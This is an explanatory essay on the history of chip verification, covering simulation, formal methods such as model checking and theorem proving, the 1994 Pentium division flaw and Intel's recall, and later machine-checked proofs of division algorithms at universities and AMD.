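# What costly failures did and did not change in hardware verification practice

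## How chips were checked before 1994

Hardware verification means checking whether a chip's design does what it should, ideally before a factory mass-produces the chip. Most of it is simulation, in which engineers run a software model of the chip on chosen or random inputs and check the results. The other approach is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets a stated property for every possible input. A computer usually produces the proof, or at least checks it.

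Late in 1994, a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall for which the company booked a charge of $475 million. Chipmakers and venture capitalists then gave formal verification much more attention and money, according to Singhal (2025), in *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design*. Most formal verification methods already existed by 1994, and one had found a bug in the Pentium's design in 1990. The recall could therefore change who used these methods and on which circuits, but it did not create them. This order of events matters when considering whether an equally expensive failure would change what AI companies do.

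### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification of what the design must do. Engineers check the design against this specification by testing or proof. For a processor, the specification is largely a list of instructions with the exact result each must give. Designers then write the logic in RTL (register-transfer level), code that defines which values the chip stores and how it computes the next ones at each clock tick. The RTL becomes a network of gates, the small circuits that compute AND, OR and NOT, and the gates become a layout of transistors and wires. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out.

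The first manufactured chips, called "first silicon", go through another round of testing. If they have serious faults, the team corrects the design and pays for a respin, which is another manufacturing pass. Some faults remain even after that. An erratum (plural errata) is a known way a shipped chip differs from its published specification, and an escape is a fault that a given stage of checking missed.

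According to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009), a new Intel processor design takes more than 500 engineers two to three years, with nine to twelve months of work after tape-out before the chip can be sold. Those figures are from after the Pentium, but the stages came in the same order then, and that order explains why a fault costs more the later it is found. While the design is still RTL, a designer can change a few lines and rerun the tests. Once the layout exists, the same change disturbs gates and wiring that other people have already tuned. After tape-out, the change requires a respin, and the fault is also harder to find because engineers can no longer observe or control most of what happens inside the chip. *Formal hardware verification methods* (1992), a survey, attributes the higher cost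 of late discovery to delay and lost production. After sale, the maker also has to deal with customers. On many later processors it can update the microcode, the low-level programs inside the processor that carry out complex instructions, but a fault in fixed wiring may leave no remedy except a software workaround or a new chip.

### Simulation and its limits

Chipmakers took simulation very seriously before 1994. *Logical Verification of the NVAX CPU Chip Design* (Anderson, 1992) is a good record of how Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check one processor. The team decided early that it could not write every interesting test by hand, so it wrote programs to generate them. Each generator built a short program of pseudorandom instructions and ran it on the simulated chip, while other software injected interrupts, memory errors and similar disturbances at irregular moments. The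 same program also ran on an existing DEC computer of the same family. If the two runs left different results in memory, something was wrong; otherwise, the process repeated on whatever machines were free.

The team simulated about a billion clock cycles on the main model of the full chip, which ran at about 13 cycles per second of computer time. At that rate, a billion cycles takes nearly two and a half years of computing, while a real chip running at tens of megahertz completes them in under a minute. Even so, the first manufactured chips had only 15 logic bugs and booted the operating system. Kantrowitz and Noack's *Functional Verification of a Multiple-issue, Pipelined, Superscalar Alpha Processor* reports eight logic bugs in the first prototype of a later DEC processor, the Alpha 21164.

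Intel went further with the Pentium, loading the chip's logic into 14 machines full of reprogrammable hardware, a technique known as emulation. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Intel reported a speed of 300 kilohertz and trillions of clock cycles before the first chips were made, enough to boot all the major operating systems and run dozens of applications. Emulation found several errata early but missed the division flaw. A trillion cycles is only about four hours of use for a chip running at 66 megahertz.

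Running simulations for longer would not have proved a chip correct, because even a simple circuit can have too many possible inputs to test. *Every Cloud*, by Hsieh, Li and Eslinger, gives the example of a comparator that compares two 32-bit numbers, which is about as simple as any circuit on a chip. Its inputs total 64 bits, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, or roughly 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at one pair per nanosecond, an optimistic speed for a simulator, would take about 585 years.

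Kaivola and colleagues give the example of a floating-point instruction, which handles numbers with fractional parts and very wide ranges. With two 80-bit operands, it has 2^160 possible inputs, about 1.5 × 10^48. At the same rate, testing them all would take around 4.6 × 10^31 years, more than a billion trillion times the age of the universe, which is too long for faster computers to help. This counts only the operands. Most circuits also store data, so their behaviour depends on earlier inputs, and every extra bit of memory can double the number of cases to test.

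Testers instead try a sample of the possible inputs, which can miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault shows up on one input in a billion, and a team tries a billion inputs at random. The chance that the team misses the fault is (1 − 1/10^9) raised to the power 10^9, or about 37 percent. Skilled teams do better by listing the situations most likely to cause trouble and steering the random tests towards them. Kaivola and colleagues, who were replacing this method, still credit it with remarkably clean designs. It works as long as the list is good, and it is worst at finding faults that appear only for rare operands in a place nobody thought to list.

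### Four kinds of proof on one small circuit

Formal verification methods differ in what they can show and how much human work they need. A very small circuit is enough to illustrate the differences.

The circuit has one input wire and two one-bit memories, *odd* and *even*. At reset, *odd* holds 0 and *even* holds 1. At each clock tick, both memories flip if the input is 1 and keep their values if it is 0. So *odd* should hold 1 exactly when an odd number of 1s has arrived. A simulation might feed in 1, 0, 1 and show *odd* going to 1, staying at 1 and returning to 0, which confirms that the circuit handles that one sequence correctly.

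**Equivalence checking** is automatic proof that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. For example, the RTL might be "if the input is 1, flip *odd*", and the gate-level version might implement this with four NAND gates (a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1). The next value of *odd* depends on two bits, its present value and the input, so all four combinations can be checked by hand. Real circuits have far too many combinations for this, so the checker needs a compact way to represent whole functions.

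In 1986, Randal Bryant supplied a way to check whether two circuits are equivalent, the ordered binary decision diagram, or BDD. It is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input bits, always in the same order, with duplicate branches merged and questions that don't affect the output removed. Once the order is fixed, each function has exactly one such diagram, so two circuits are equivalent if and only if their diagrams are identical. Later tools often use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for an input on which the two circuits differ, and if it proves that none exists, they are equivalent.

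The check cannot show whether the RTL itself was correct. If the designer had mistakenly written "flip when the input is 0" and the gates implemented that, the check would pass.

**Model checking** automatically explores every reachable state of a design to see whether a property always holds, so nobody has to write a proof. A natural property here is that *odd* and *even* never hold the same value. Two bits give four conceivable states, written 01, 10, 00 and 11, with *odd* first. The checker starts from the reset state, 01. One tick later the circuit is in 01 or 10, depending on the input, and from 10 it can again reach only those two states. The search ends there because there are no new states to explore. Since 00 and 11 are not reachable, the property holds at every tick, for input sequences of any length.

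Suppose instead that a wiring mistake makes *even* flip on every tick. The checker then returns a counterexample in which an input of 0 puts the circuit in 00. Edmund Clarke, who co-invented model checking, writes in Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008) that some people use it only for its counterexamples.

Size limits the checker because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of conceivable states. Singhal notes that 3 bits make 8 states, 10 bits make 1,024 and 30 bits make more than a billion. Researchers call this the state explosion problem. The checker also tests only the properties it is given, so a broken circuit whose memories never flip would still satisfy "*odd* and *even* always differ".

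BDDs eased the first problem because one diagram can represent an enormous set of states. This approach is called symbolic model checking. SAT solvers came into model checking later, in 1999, with a variant that links copies of the circuit end to end, one for each clock tick, and searches for an input sequence that leads to a bad state within a set number of ticks, such as 20. If there is none, the design is safe for those 20 ticks, but the result doesn't cover any later ones.

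**Symbolic simulation** resembles ordinary simulation, except that the inputs are variables. If the circuit receives *a*, then *b*, then *c*, *odd* holds first *a*, then *a* ⊕ *b*, then *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". One run covers all eight three-tick input sequences, and the checker can compare the final formula with the one in the specification.

In 1990, Bryant and Carl-Johan Seger worked on a version of the method with a third value, X, for "unknown". It became the basis of symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE), the form Intel came to use most. To show that *odd* keeps its value when the input is 0, one can leave *even* at X instead of giving it a variable. This saves little in such a small example but a lot in a processor, where most stored bits don't affect the instruction being checked. If too much is unknown, however, the result is also X and the check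 is inconclusive. A run also covers only a fixed number of ticks. That suits an arithmetic unit, which produces a result a known number of ticks after receiving an instruction, but it suits control logic with a lot of feedback much less well.

**Theorem proving** means building a proof, with a person guiding it, that a program checks step by step. We can now prove the claim we care about, that after any number *n* of ticks, *odd* holds 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. The proof is by induction. At *n* = 0, no 1s have arrived and *odd* holds 0, so the claim is true. Suppose the claim is true after *n* ticks. A 0 then changes neither the count nor the memory, while a 1 switches the count between odd and even and flips the memory. The claim is therefore true after *n* + 1 ticks.

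The argument assumes no limit on time or size, and with more work the same style of proof can cover a whole processor. But such proofs are laborious, and Clarke, who favours the rival method, estimates that the interactive work may take a user months.

Even a complete proof is about a mathematical model of a circuit. Paulson (2018), in *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)*, a memoir of the British pioneer of hardware proof, points out that such models usually leave out voltages and delays. In Gordon's framework, a circuit that connects power to ground satisfies every specification, because the connection is modelled as 1 = 0, from which anything follows, even though the actual chip would burn.

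### What existed by 1994

Theorem proving had the longest record. By 1983 Gordon, at Cambridge, had verified a simple computer of his own design. The work took several months, including repairs to the prover, and he estimated that a second, similar machine would take two to four weeks. Later in the decade Avra Cohn, also at Cambridge, used Gordon's next prover, HOL, on VIPER, a 32-bit microprocessor for British military use. The proof was a landmark, but marketing material soon oversold it. Cohn responded with a paper explaining that the proof did not extend to the gate level and that the specification omitted some important operating modes. Cohn also wrote that verification relates two models, and that their connection to the designer's intention and to the physical device is "uncheckable and possibly imperfect". By 1991 a survey of HOL users listed more than eighty projects worldwide.

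Model checking was newer and developed faster. Clarke and Allen Emerson published the idea in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis developed it independently at about the same time. Clarke's early checker could handle only 10,000 to 100,000 states, but one of his students used model checking to find a bug in a circuit from a standard textbook on chip design. In 1987 another student, Kenneth McMillan, realized that BDDs could represent the states, which allowed model checking to handle more than 10^20 of them.

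In 1992 Clarke's group used McMillan's program, SMV, to check the Futurebus+ standard's rules for keeping copies of the same data consistent across several processors. Engineers had been working on those rules since 1988 and had checked them only informally. SMV found several errors that nobody had noticed.

Industry had tried model checking too. Between 1987 and 1989, Robert Kurshan at AT&T used a model checker called COSPAN on a communications chip. The company had shelved the project because it expected the work to take 30 staff-years. Kurshan and a few colleagues finished it in six staff-years, after checking more than 200 properties. The chip ran at half the expected speed, partly because they had simplified the design to make it easier to verify, but it did well in system tests. Kurshan expected many requests and got none. The designers would not rely on research software without official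 support, and the internal tools group would not support it until about 20 design teams had asked.

In 1990 Kurshan gave a short course at Intel's site in Israel, and engineers there issued a challenge to verify the cache protocol of the P5, the chip that Intel would sell as the Pentium. They had simulated the protocol for 13 months with billions of test inputs and knew of no remaining problems. Kurshan wrote a model from their sketches and ran the checker. For ten days, every bug it reported turned out to be a mistake in the model, which Kurshan then corrected. With the nineteenth version, the checker found an error that the designers confirmed was a real bug in their design.

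By Kurshan's account, Intel offered AT&T $250,000 for the tool, AT&T asked for $2.5 million, and the talks collapsed after about a year. He was recounting a personal success many years later, so he may have embellished the details. But Limor Fix's chapter in the same volume, edited by Grumberg and Veith, gives Intel's side and also dates the company's pioneering work on model checking to 1990. (Its title, which refers to fifteen years of "formal property verification" at Intel, would suggest 1993.) Fix writes that Intel's engineers began using the tools on hardware designs in 1995. Intel's research on property checking therefore began years before the recall, and regular use by design teams came just after it. The recall may have sped up that adoption, but the research could have led to it anyway.

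IBM also had an in-house model checker, RuleBase, which used an enhanced SMV as its engine and which Singhal dates to 1993. Equivalence checking had existed as an idea since about 1980 and became practical for larger circuits once BDDs were available. By Kurshan's account, big designers such as Intel and IBM were beginning to see around 1990, before any recall, that their chips were becoming too complex to test.

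Formal methods were weakest on arithmetic. Bryant proved in 1991 that BDDs for integer multiplication must grow exponentially with the number of bits in the operands. Division has the same problem, because the natural way to state that a quotient is right is to multiply it back by the divisor. In Bryant's later experiments, with 15 minutes of computing, BDDs could prove that (*x* × *y*) × *z* always equals *x* × (*y* × *z*) only for numbers of up to 8 bits. A leading SAT solver reached 5 bits, and trying every combination reached 12. Theorem provers avoid this exponential growth, but someone has to build up the mathematics in them first, and in 1994 that work had hardly begun for the numbers inside a floating-point unit. Paulson notes that many provers did not yet support negative numbers.

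## The Pentium division flaw and the recall, 1994–1995

The Pentium's flaw was in arithmetic, where the proof methods of 1994 were weakest. Intel's previous processor, the 486, produced one bit of a quotient per clock cycle. For the Pentium, which went on sale in 1993, Intel switched to SRT, a division method that is twice as fast. SRT is named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. Intel's competitors had already used it in their chips.

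### How the Pentium divides

Each step of ordinary long division picks one digit of the answer, subtracts that digit times the divisor, and multiplies the remainder by ten. The Pentium does the same in base 4, so each step yields two bits, but its digits run from −2 to 2 instead of from 0 to 3. Multiplying by these digits is simple in hardware, because doubling a binary number only means shifting it one place. Negative digits also let the chip correct a digit that was too high when it picks the next one. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) illustrates this in decimal with 29, where a first digit of 3 can be followed by −1, since 30 − 1 = 29.

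If *d* is the divisor, *p* the current remainder and *q* the chosen digit, the next remainder is 4(*p* − *qd*). *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows that this gives the right quotient as long as the magnitude of the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor. Even if every remaining digit were 2, the digits would add up to only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so they could not account for a larger remainder.

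Within the limit, at least one digit always works, and sometimes two do. For example, if the remainder is one and a half times the divisor, the chip can use either 1 or 2. But Edelman points out that the algorithm never recovers from an invalid digit, although people often described SRT as self-correcting.

Since the digit only has to be roughly right, the chip can look it up instead of calculating it. It uses the first seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to find a cell in a table of 2,048 cells. Intel's designers put 0 in the cells beyond the 8/3 limit, which a correct division never reaches. The flaw was that five cells just inside the limit also held 0 when they should have held 2.

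To save time, the chip also stores the remainder as two numbers and does not fully add them at each step, because carries would have to travel through all the digits. For the lookup, it cuts both numbers off after the third binary place and adds the shortened numbers. The sum it uses can therefore be lower than the true remainder by up to 1/4.

### 4195835 divided by 3145727

Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, worked out the best-known failing division in November 1994. In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Coe recounts that he deduced the chip's division method from a list of wrong answers that someone had posted online and predicted that this division would fail. He did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to test it. The correct quotient is 1.333820449, but the shop's Pentium gave 1.333739069.

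Before dividing, the chip scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2. The dividend becomes 1.000365 (times 2^22) and the divisor 1.4999995 (times 2^21).

| Step | Remainder, correct chip | Digit | Remainder, flawed chip | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00037 | 1 | 1.00037 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.99854 | −1 | −1.99854 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.99415 | −1 | −1.99415 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.97662 | −1 | −1.97662 | −1 |
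| 5 | −1.90647 | −1 | −1.90647 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.62589 | −1 | −1.62589 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.50358 | −1 | −0.50358 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.98568 | 2 | 3.98568 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.94271 | 2 | 3.94271 | **0** |
| 10 | 3.77086 | 2 | −0.22914 | 0 |
| 11 | 3.08345 | 2 | −0.91656 | −1 |

At step 9 the remainder is just inside the limit, which is almost exactly 4 for this divisor. The correct digit is 2, but the flawed table supplies 0, so the chip subtracts nothing and multiplies the remainder by 4, which gives 15.77086. The register only holds values from −8 to 8, so the number wraps around by 16 and becomes −0.22914. The division then continues normally with a remainder that is 16 too low.

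By step 10 the chip has multiplied the remainder by 4 nine times, so losing 16 there is equivalent to subtracting 16/4^9 from the scaled dividend. Multiplying by 2^22 to undo the scaling gives exactly 256, so the Pentium in effect divided 4195579 by 3145727.

The remainder at step 8 was even larger but caused no error, because the cut-off made the chip look up 3.75, and that cell correctly held 2. At step 9 the chip looked up 3.875, whose cell was one of the five bad ones.

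### A copying error or a mathematical one

Intel attributed the flaw to a clerical error. According to its white paper of 30 November 1994, engineers generated the table correctly, but a script that transferred it into the chip's circuitry left out a few entries. Intel's *Pentium Processor Specification Update*, which lists known faults, likewise gives the cause as five omitted entries.

Three decades later, Shirriff examined a flawed Pentium under a microscope and reconstructed the table from the pattern of transistors. He found 16 missing entries, one for each of the table's 16 divisor columns. They follow a sloping line that is an eighth too low. Because the chip may look up a value slightly below the true remainder, a designer has to lower some of the boundaries between digits by an eighth. The boundary at the top of the table must stay where it is, but Intel appears to have lowered it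 too. By luck, a division can never reach 11 of the 16 missing entries, so only five cause errors.

This explanation fits the evidence much better than a faulty copy, since a copying accident would be unlikely to remove exactly the cells along one mathematical line. Pratt had already suspected the same mistake in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995), without opening a chip. Shirriff thinks Intel's statement may have been technically true, if the "script" was the program that calculated the table.

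In a third account, Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table late in the project, relying on a faulty proof that the testers trusted. Shirriff doubts this, because the original table had unused rows that anyone trying to save space would have removed first.

Comparing the chip with the intended table would have exposed the fault if a script dropped entries, but not if the intended table was itself wrong. The Pentium had a built-in circuit for testing the table, but it could not detect the fault because the table held exactly what the designers had put in it. Someone would have had to check the table against the mathematics of division, as researchers began to do in 1995.

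Intel fixed the flaw by filling all the unused cells on that side of the table with 2, which removed the faulty boundary. The corrected table was also smaller, needing 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

### Why random tests missed it

The five bad cells out of 2,048 were harder to find by testing than their number suggests, because divisions do not visit the cells equally often. Edelman proved that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only after both halves of the stored remainder have built up long runs of ones. The divisor has to supply those ones. Coe and Tang (1995), in *It takes six ones to reach a flaw*, proved that bits 5 to 10 of a failing divisor, counting from the first bit after the binary point, must all be ones. The four bits before them must also match one of the five bad columns.

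Five of the 16 possible four-bit patterns are bad, and one in 64 of the divisors with those patterns has the six ones. So only 5 in 1,024 random divisors, or about one in 205, are at risk. About one random pair of dividend and divisor in 8.8 billion fails, which means an at-risk divisor gives a wrong answer for only about one dividend in 43 million.

A division takes about 39 clock cycles, so testers would need roughly 340 billion cycles of random division to expect one failure. That would take more than 800 years at the speed of DEC's full-chip simulation, 13 cycles per second. Intel's hardware emulator, which ran at 300 kilohertz, would have needed about 13 days, which was feasible. But Intel used it largely to run operating systems and applications, which seldom divide. If one instruction in 16,000 is a division, as IBM later assumed, a trillion cycles of such software contain only about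 50 million divisions, and the chance that any of them fails is about 0.6 percent.

A failure would also have been easy to overlook. Edelman shows that the first eight base-4 digits are always correct, because the runs of ones take time to build up. For two numbers between 1 and 2, the quotient is therefore never wrong by more than about 0.00005. An error that small would not stop an operating system from booting, so to notice it, a tester had to compare the answer digit by digit with a trusted one.

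Once Intel had real chips, the rarity of the error was a weaker excuse for missing it. Pratt puts the rate at one error per 75 minutes of continuous random division. In November 1994, Andreas Kaiser, a programmer in Germany, ran about 25 billion random reciprocals in a day and found 23 that failed. Tests aimed at the edges of the table could have found the flaw even faster, but only if someone had suspected the edges. Pratt argues that engineers who believe a table cell is unreachable won't write a test for it. He also warns that a proof checked only by hand can do harm by making a machine-checked one seem unnecessary.

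### From discovery to recall

Intel found the flaw itself in May or June 1994, apparently while testing a similar division unit for its next processor. It considered the flaw trivial, prepared a corrected version of the chip, and told neither the public nor the computer makers that bought its processors.

Meanwhile, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, primes that differ by 2. He calculated the sums on several computers and in two different ways so that he could check the results against each other. On 13 June he noticed a discrepancy. Nicely (2011) recalls in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that he spent the next four months ruling out his own code, a compiler that did have bugs, and the motherboard as the cause. By 22 October he had reproduced an error on three Pentiums, one of them on display in an office supply store.

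Nicely called Intel's technical support on 24 October and got no useful answer. On 30 October he emailed about a dozen people and magazines, and one recipient passed the message to a colleague, who posted it on the online service CompuServe. An Intel manager called him on 2 November to say that the company already knew about the fault, and sent him replacement chips. *Electronic Engineering Times* published the story on 7 November. CNN reported it about two weeks later, and by Thanksgiving, 24 November, it was in the *New York Times* and on the front page of the *Boston Globe*.

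Intel's first policy was to replace chips for people who needed the accuracy. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap's report in a trade newsletter that December, describes a telephone hotline. Callers who said they did heavy numerical work got a new chip after leaving a $400 deposit to ensure that they returned the old one. Intel tried to talk everyone else out of a replacement. According to Gwennap, anyone who insisted would eventually get one, but Shirriff writes that customers who couldn't convince an Intel engineer did not. Owners resented having to justify themselves.

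On 12 December IBM announced it was suspending sales of Pentium computers and published its own study of the flaw. Intel reversed its policy on 20 December (Shirriff says the 19th) and offered a replacement to every owner who requested one, without asking whether they needed it. In newspaper advertisements, Intel apologised for its handling of what it still called "an extremely minor technical problem". On 17 January 1995 Intel announced the $475 million charge, which covered replacements and the write-off of flawed chips.

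Gwennap's article was dated six days after Intel changed its replacement policy, but he still assumed the old policy and expected the replacement programme to cost less than $10 million. He estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million flawed chips and that replacing one would cost about $250, so a complete recall would cost over $1 billion. At that price, Intel's $475 million charge would cover at most 1.9 million chips, so Intel evidently expected most owners not to request a replacement.

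### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel and IBM published wildly different estimates of how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division fails | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely. IBM Research (1994) objected that real calculations begin with short decimal numbers, which often produce divisors that can trigger the flaw. In binary, for example, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3 and contains a long run of ones. IBM added and subtracted random prices such as $4.57 and found that about one result in 300 was a risky divisor. It used a lower rate of one in 1,000 for its estimate and guessed that one dividend in 100,000 would then cause an error, which gives one failure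 in 100 million divisions.

That accounts for a factor of only about 90. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 4,200, comes from the assumed number of divisions. IBM assumed that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating spreadsheets, at nearly 5,000 divisions per second. Gwennap thought this absurd, since most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second and largely repeat the same divisions. He also noted that IBM sold processors that competed with Intel's.

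However, IBM was right that ordinary data aren't random bits. Pratt divided whole numbers below 100 after reducing each by a millionth, and about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Shirriff considers such inputs contrived. In a less tailored experiment, Pratt started with the number 1 and combined the results by random arithmetic, and about one division in 4 million failed, roughly a thousand times Intel's rate.

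The evidence from actual use favours Intel. Nicely notes that about a million people had used Pentiums for more than a year without anyone else noticing the flaw. His college later left two flawed machines in public use for five years and offered a reward for an error that arose naturally, but nobody claimed the reward. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (archived 2018) reports no natural occurrence in the company's large set of tests for its mathematics software. This evidence suggests that errors rarely mattered, though some may have gone unnoticed because the chip gave no sign when it was wrong.

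Gwennap estimated that heavy numerical work, such as an engineering program doing 100 million divisions a day, would produce a wrong result about every three months. Nicely thought that the flaw would affect fewer than 1 percent of users and that fixing it was not worth more than $100 million.

### Why a small error cost so much

Intel couldn't repair the chips in the field, because the faulty table was built into the circuitry and the Pentium's microcode couldn't be changed. (Intel's next processor accepted microcode updates.) Software could avoid the fault, and Coe, Cleve Moler of MathWorks and others worked with Intel on a method that MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* describes. Before each division, the program checks whether the divisor could trigger the fault. If so, it multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged but produces a divisor that is safe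 to use. This only helped people who obtained new versions of their programs. For other programs, the remedy was a new chip, and fitting it usually meant a trip to a service centre.

Anyone with a spreadsheet could also check for the fault. The formula (4195835 / 3145727) \* 3145727 should return 4195835, but a flawed Pentium returned 4195579 every time. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested to Shirriff that this easy test drove the outcry, since Intel could hardly tell customers they would never see an error they could produce themselves.

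Intel had also advertised the Pentium heavily to the public. Pentium owners knew the name of their processor, and many had bought the computer because of it. By contrast, when some of Intel's early 386 processors made multiplication errors that came and went with temperature and voltage, the company labelled those chips for 16-bit software only and kept selling them, and the episode was soon forgotten.

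The charge therefore mostly reflects the number of chips sold, the lack of a cheap repair and the damage to the brand, not the harm that wrong divisions did. Colwell even thought the affair might have helped Intel on balance, by making the Pentium famous and showing that the company would stand behind it.

### What changed at once

Apart from the corrected chips, the clearest immediate change was that Intel began disclosing faults publicly. In March 1995 Gwennap reported that Intel had for the first time published the list of known faults in one of its flagship processors. Computer makers and large software companies had previously received such lists under nondisclosure agreements. Intel now promised monthly updates and said it would make new faults public about 30 days after those customers heard of them. Gwennap linked the decision directly to criticism of Intel's silence about the division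 flaw, so Intel's public errata lists date from this episode. MIPS Technologies, another processor company, already published its own.

Intel's new openness about faults covered the Pentium and its successor but not the 486, which still had uncorrected bugs. It also left out faults in certain features that Intel kept secret, and Intel declined to rank the faults by seriousness. Nicely feared that the recall might eventually make companies less open, because a company that expects to replace every faulty chip has more reason to conceal faults.

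The list also shows how narrow the new standard of replacement was. It includes a flaw in an instruction that converts numbers to integers. For certain values that are too large, the instruction returns zero without raising the required error signal. Like the division flaw, this was a silent arithmetic error. It probably affected very few programs, since common programming languages avoid the rounding modes in which it occurs. Intel left it in every version of the 60 and 66 MHz Pentium, including the one that corrected division, and planned no further version to fix it.

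## Proofs of division at universities and AMD, 1995 onward

The Pentium's table was a good target for proof because checking a single division step is enough to find a wrong cell. Each step turns the remainder *p* into 4(*p* − *qd*), where *q* is the chosen digit and *d* the divisor, so the next remainder stays within the 8/3 limit if *p* − *qd* is at most 2/3 of *d* in magnitude. A table is therefore correct if the digit in each cell meets the 2/3 condition for every remainder and divisor that can lead the chip to that cell. By induction, the remainder then stays within the limit at every step, and after *n* steps the digits give a quotient within (8/3)/4^*n* of the true one.

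The Pentium's bad cells fail this check. At step 9 of Coe's division, the remainder *p* is 3.94271 and the divisor *d* is just under 1.5, so *p* − *qd* must not exceed 1. The correct digit, *q* = 2, leaves 0.94271, but the flawed table gives *q* = 0, which leaves 3.94271.

### Three proofs of SRT division

By the end of 1996, three research groups had used computers to prove versions of this argument. Randal Bryant, at Carnegie Mellon University, used his BDDs. These are too large for a complete division but stay small for a single step, which needs only a lookup, some shifts and some additions. Bryant showed that Intel could have found the wrong table entries this way, and he used the same analysis to generate a correct table.

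Edmund Clarke, Steven German and Xudong Zhao described a divider like the Pentium's as a set of algebraic relations between real numbers. A theorem prover with built-in computer algebra then completed the proofs with little guidance. At SRI International, a research institute in California, Harald Rueß, Natarajan Shankar and Mandayam Srivas used the theorem prover PVS to prove that SRT division works in any base. They then applied this result to a base-4 divider with a specific lookup table.

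These proofs would probably have caught the flaw before the Pentium shipped. The evidence in *Intel's $475 million error* points to a mistake in the table's definition, and in that case any of the three proofs would have failed at the bad cells. If instead a script dropped five entries from a correct table, as Intel said, a proof about the original table would have succeeded and the chip would still have been wrong. The researchers also already knew which part of the chip was wrong, which made it much easier to decide what to prove.

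The proofs also left out a large part of what a divider does. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996) point out in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* that none of the proofs needed to define a floating-point number or rounding. This made no difference for the Pentium, which rounded correctly, but the IEEE 754 standard requires a divider to return the exact quotient rounded once. Paul Miner, at NASA, soon filled part of this gap. *Formal Verification of the VAMP Floating Point Unit* credits Miner and Leathrum with checking a general class of division algorithms, including SRT, against the IEEE standard.

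Researchers also applied proof to square roots, since many processors calculate them by a method similar to the one used for division. Leeser and O'Leary (1995), who cited the Pentium flaw as a reason for such work, verified a square-root unit like the one in the MIPS R4400 processor. They first proved the algorithm correct, then used a theorem prover to connect it to the hardware through a series of optimisations.

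### How AMD's K5 divides

AMD, Intel's competitor in PC processors, was then finishing its first Pentium-class chip, the K5 (also called the AMD5K86). The SRT proofs were little help to AMD because the K5 divided by a different method, using a 32-line microcode program and the chip's existing circuits for addition and multiplication.

The program first estimates the reciprocal of the divisor by looking up the divisor's first eight bits in a table of 128 entries. This gives a value within 3/512, or about 0.6 percent, of the true reciprocal. The program then improves the estimate twice by the Newton–Raphson method, which replaces an estimate *s* of 1/*d* with *s*(2 − *sd*). Apart from rounding, each round squares the relative error, so two rounds reduce it from 0.6 percent to about 1.2 parts in a billion. Rounding adds a little, but the total stays below 2^−28, or 3.7 parts in a billion.

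The program then builds the quotient from four "digits", each a floating-point number with 24 bits of precision. For each one, it multiplies the remainder by the estimated reciprocal, rounds the result to get the digit, and subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder. Moore and colleagues illustrate this in decimal by dividing 430 by 12, with two-figure digits and 0.083 as the estimate of 1/12.

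| Remainder | Remainder × 0.083 | Digit after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 35.69 | 36 |
| −2 | −0.166 | −0.17 |
| 0.04 | 0.00332 | 0.0034 |
| −0.0008 | −0.0000664 | −0.000067 |

The first digit, 36, is too high because 36 × 12 = 432, which is more than 430, so the second digit is negative to compensate. The four digits add up to 35.833333, leaving a remainder of 0.000004.

Finally, the program adds the digits, starting with the smallest, and rounds the sum. Each addition may also need rounding, and rounding more than once can give the wrong answer. For example, 1.46 rounded to one decimal place is 1.5, which then rounds to 2, although the nearest whole number to 1.46 is 1. The K5 avoids this with "sticky" rounding in all but the last addition. Sticky rounding cuts the number off at a fixed length and, if this removes anything other than zeros, sets the last remaining bit to 1 to record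 that the shortened value is not exact. A later rounding that keeps at least two fewer bits then gives the same result as rounding the exact value once.

### The theorem and its proof

AMD needed to know whether this scheme always produced a correctly rounded quotient. Brock, Kaufmann and Moore explain in *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors* that AMD could not show its proprietary algorithm to outside experts in numerical computing, and had no time for the slow process by which mathematicians come to trust a proof. In May 1995 AMD hired Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI), of Austin, Texas, to construct a proof and check it by computer. J Strother Moore and Matt Kaufmann of CLI worked with Tom Lynch, the AMD engineer who had designed the algorithm.

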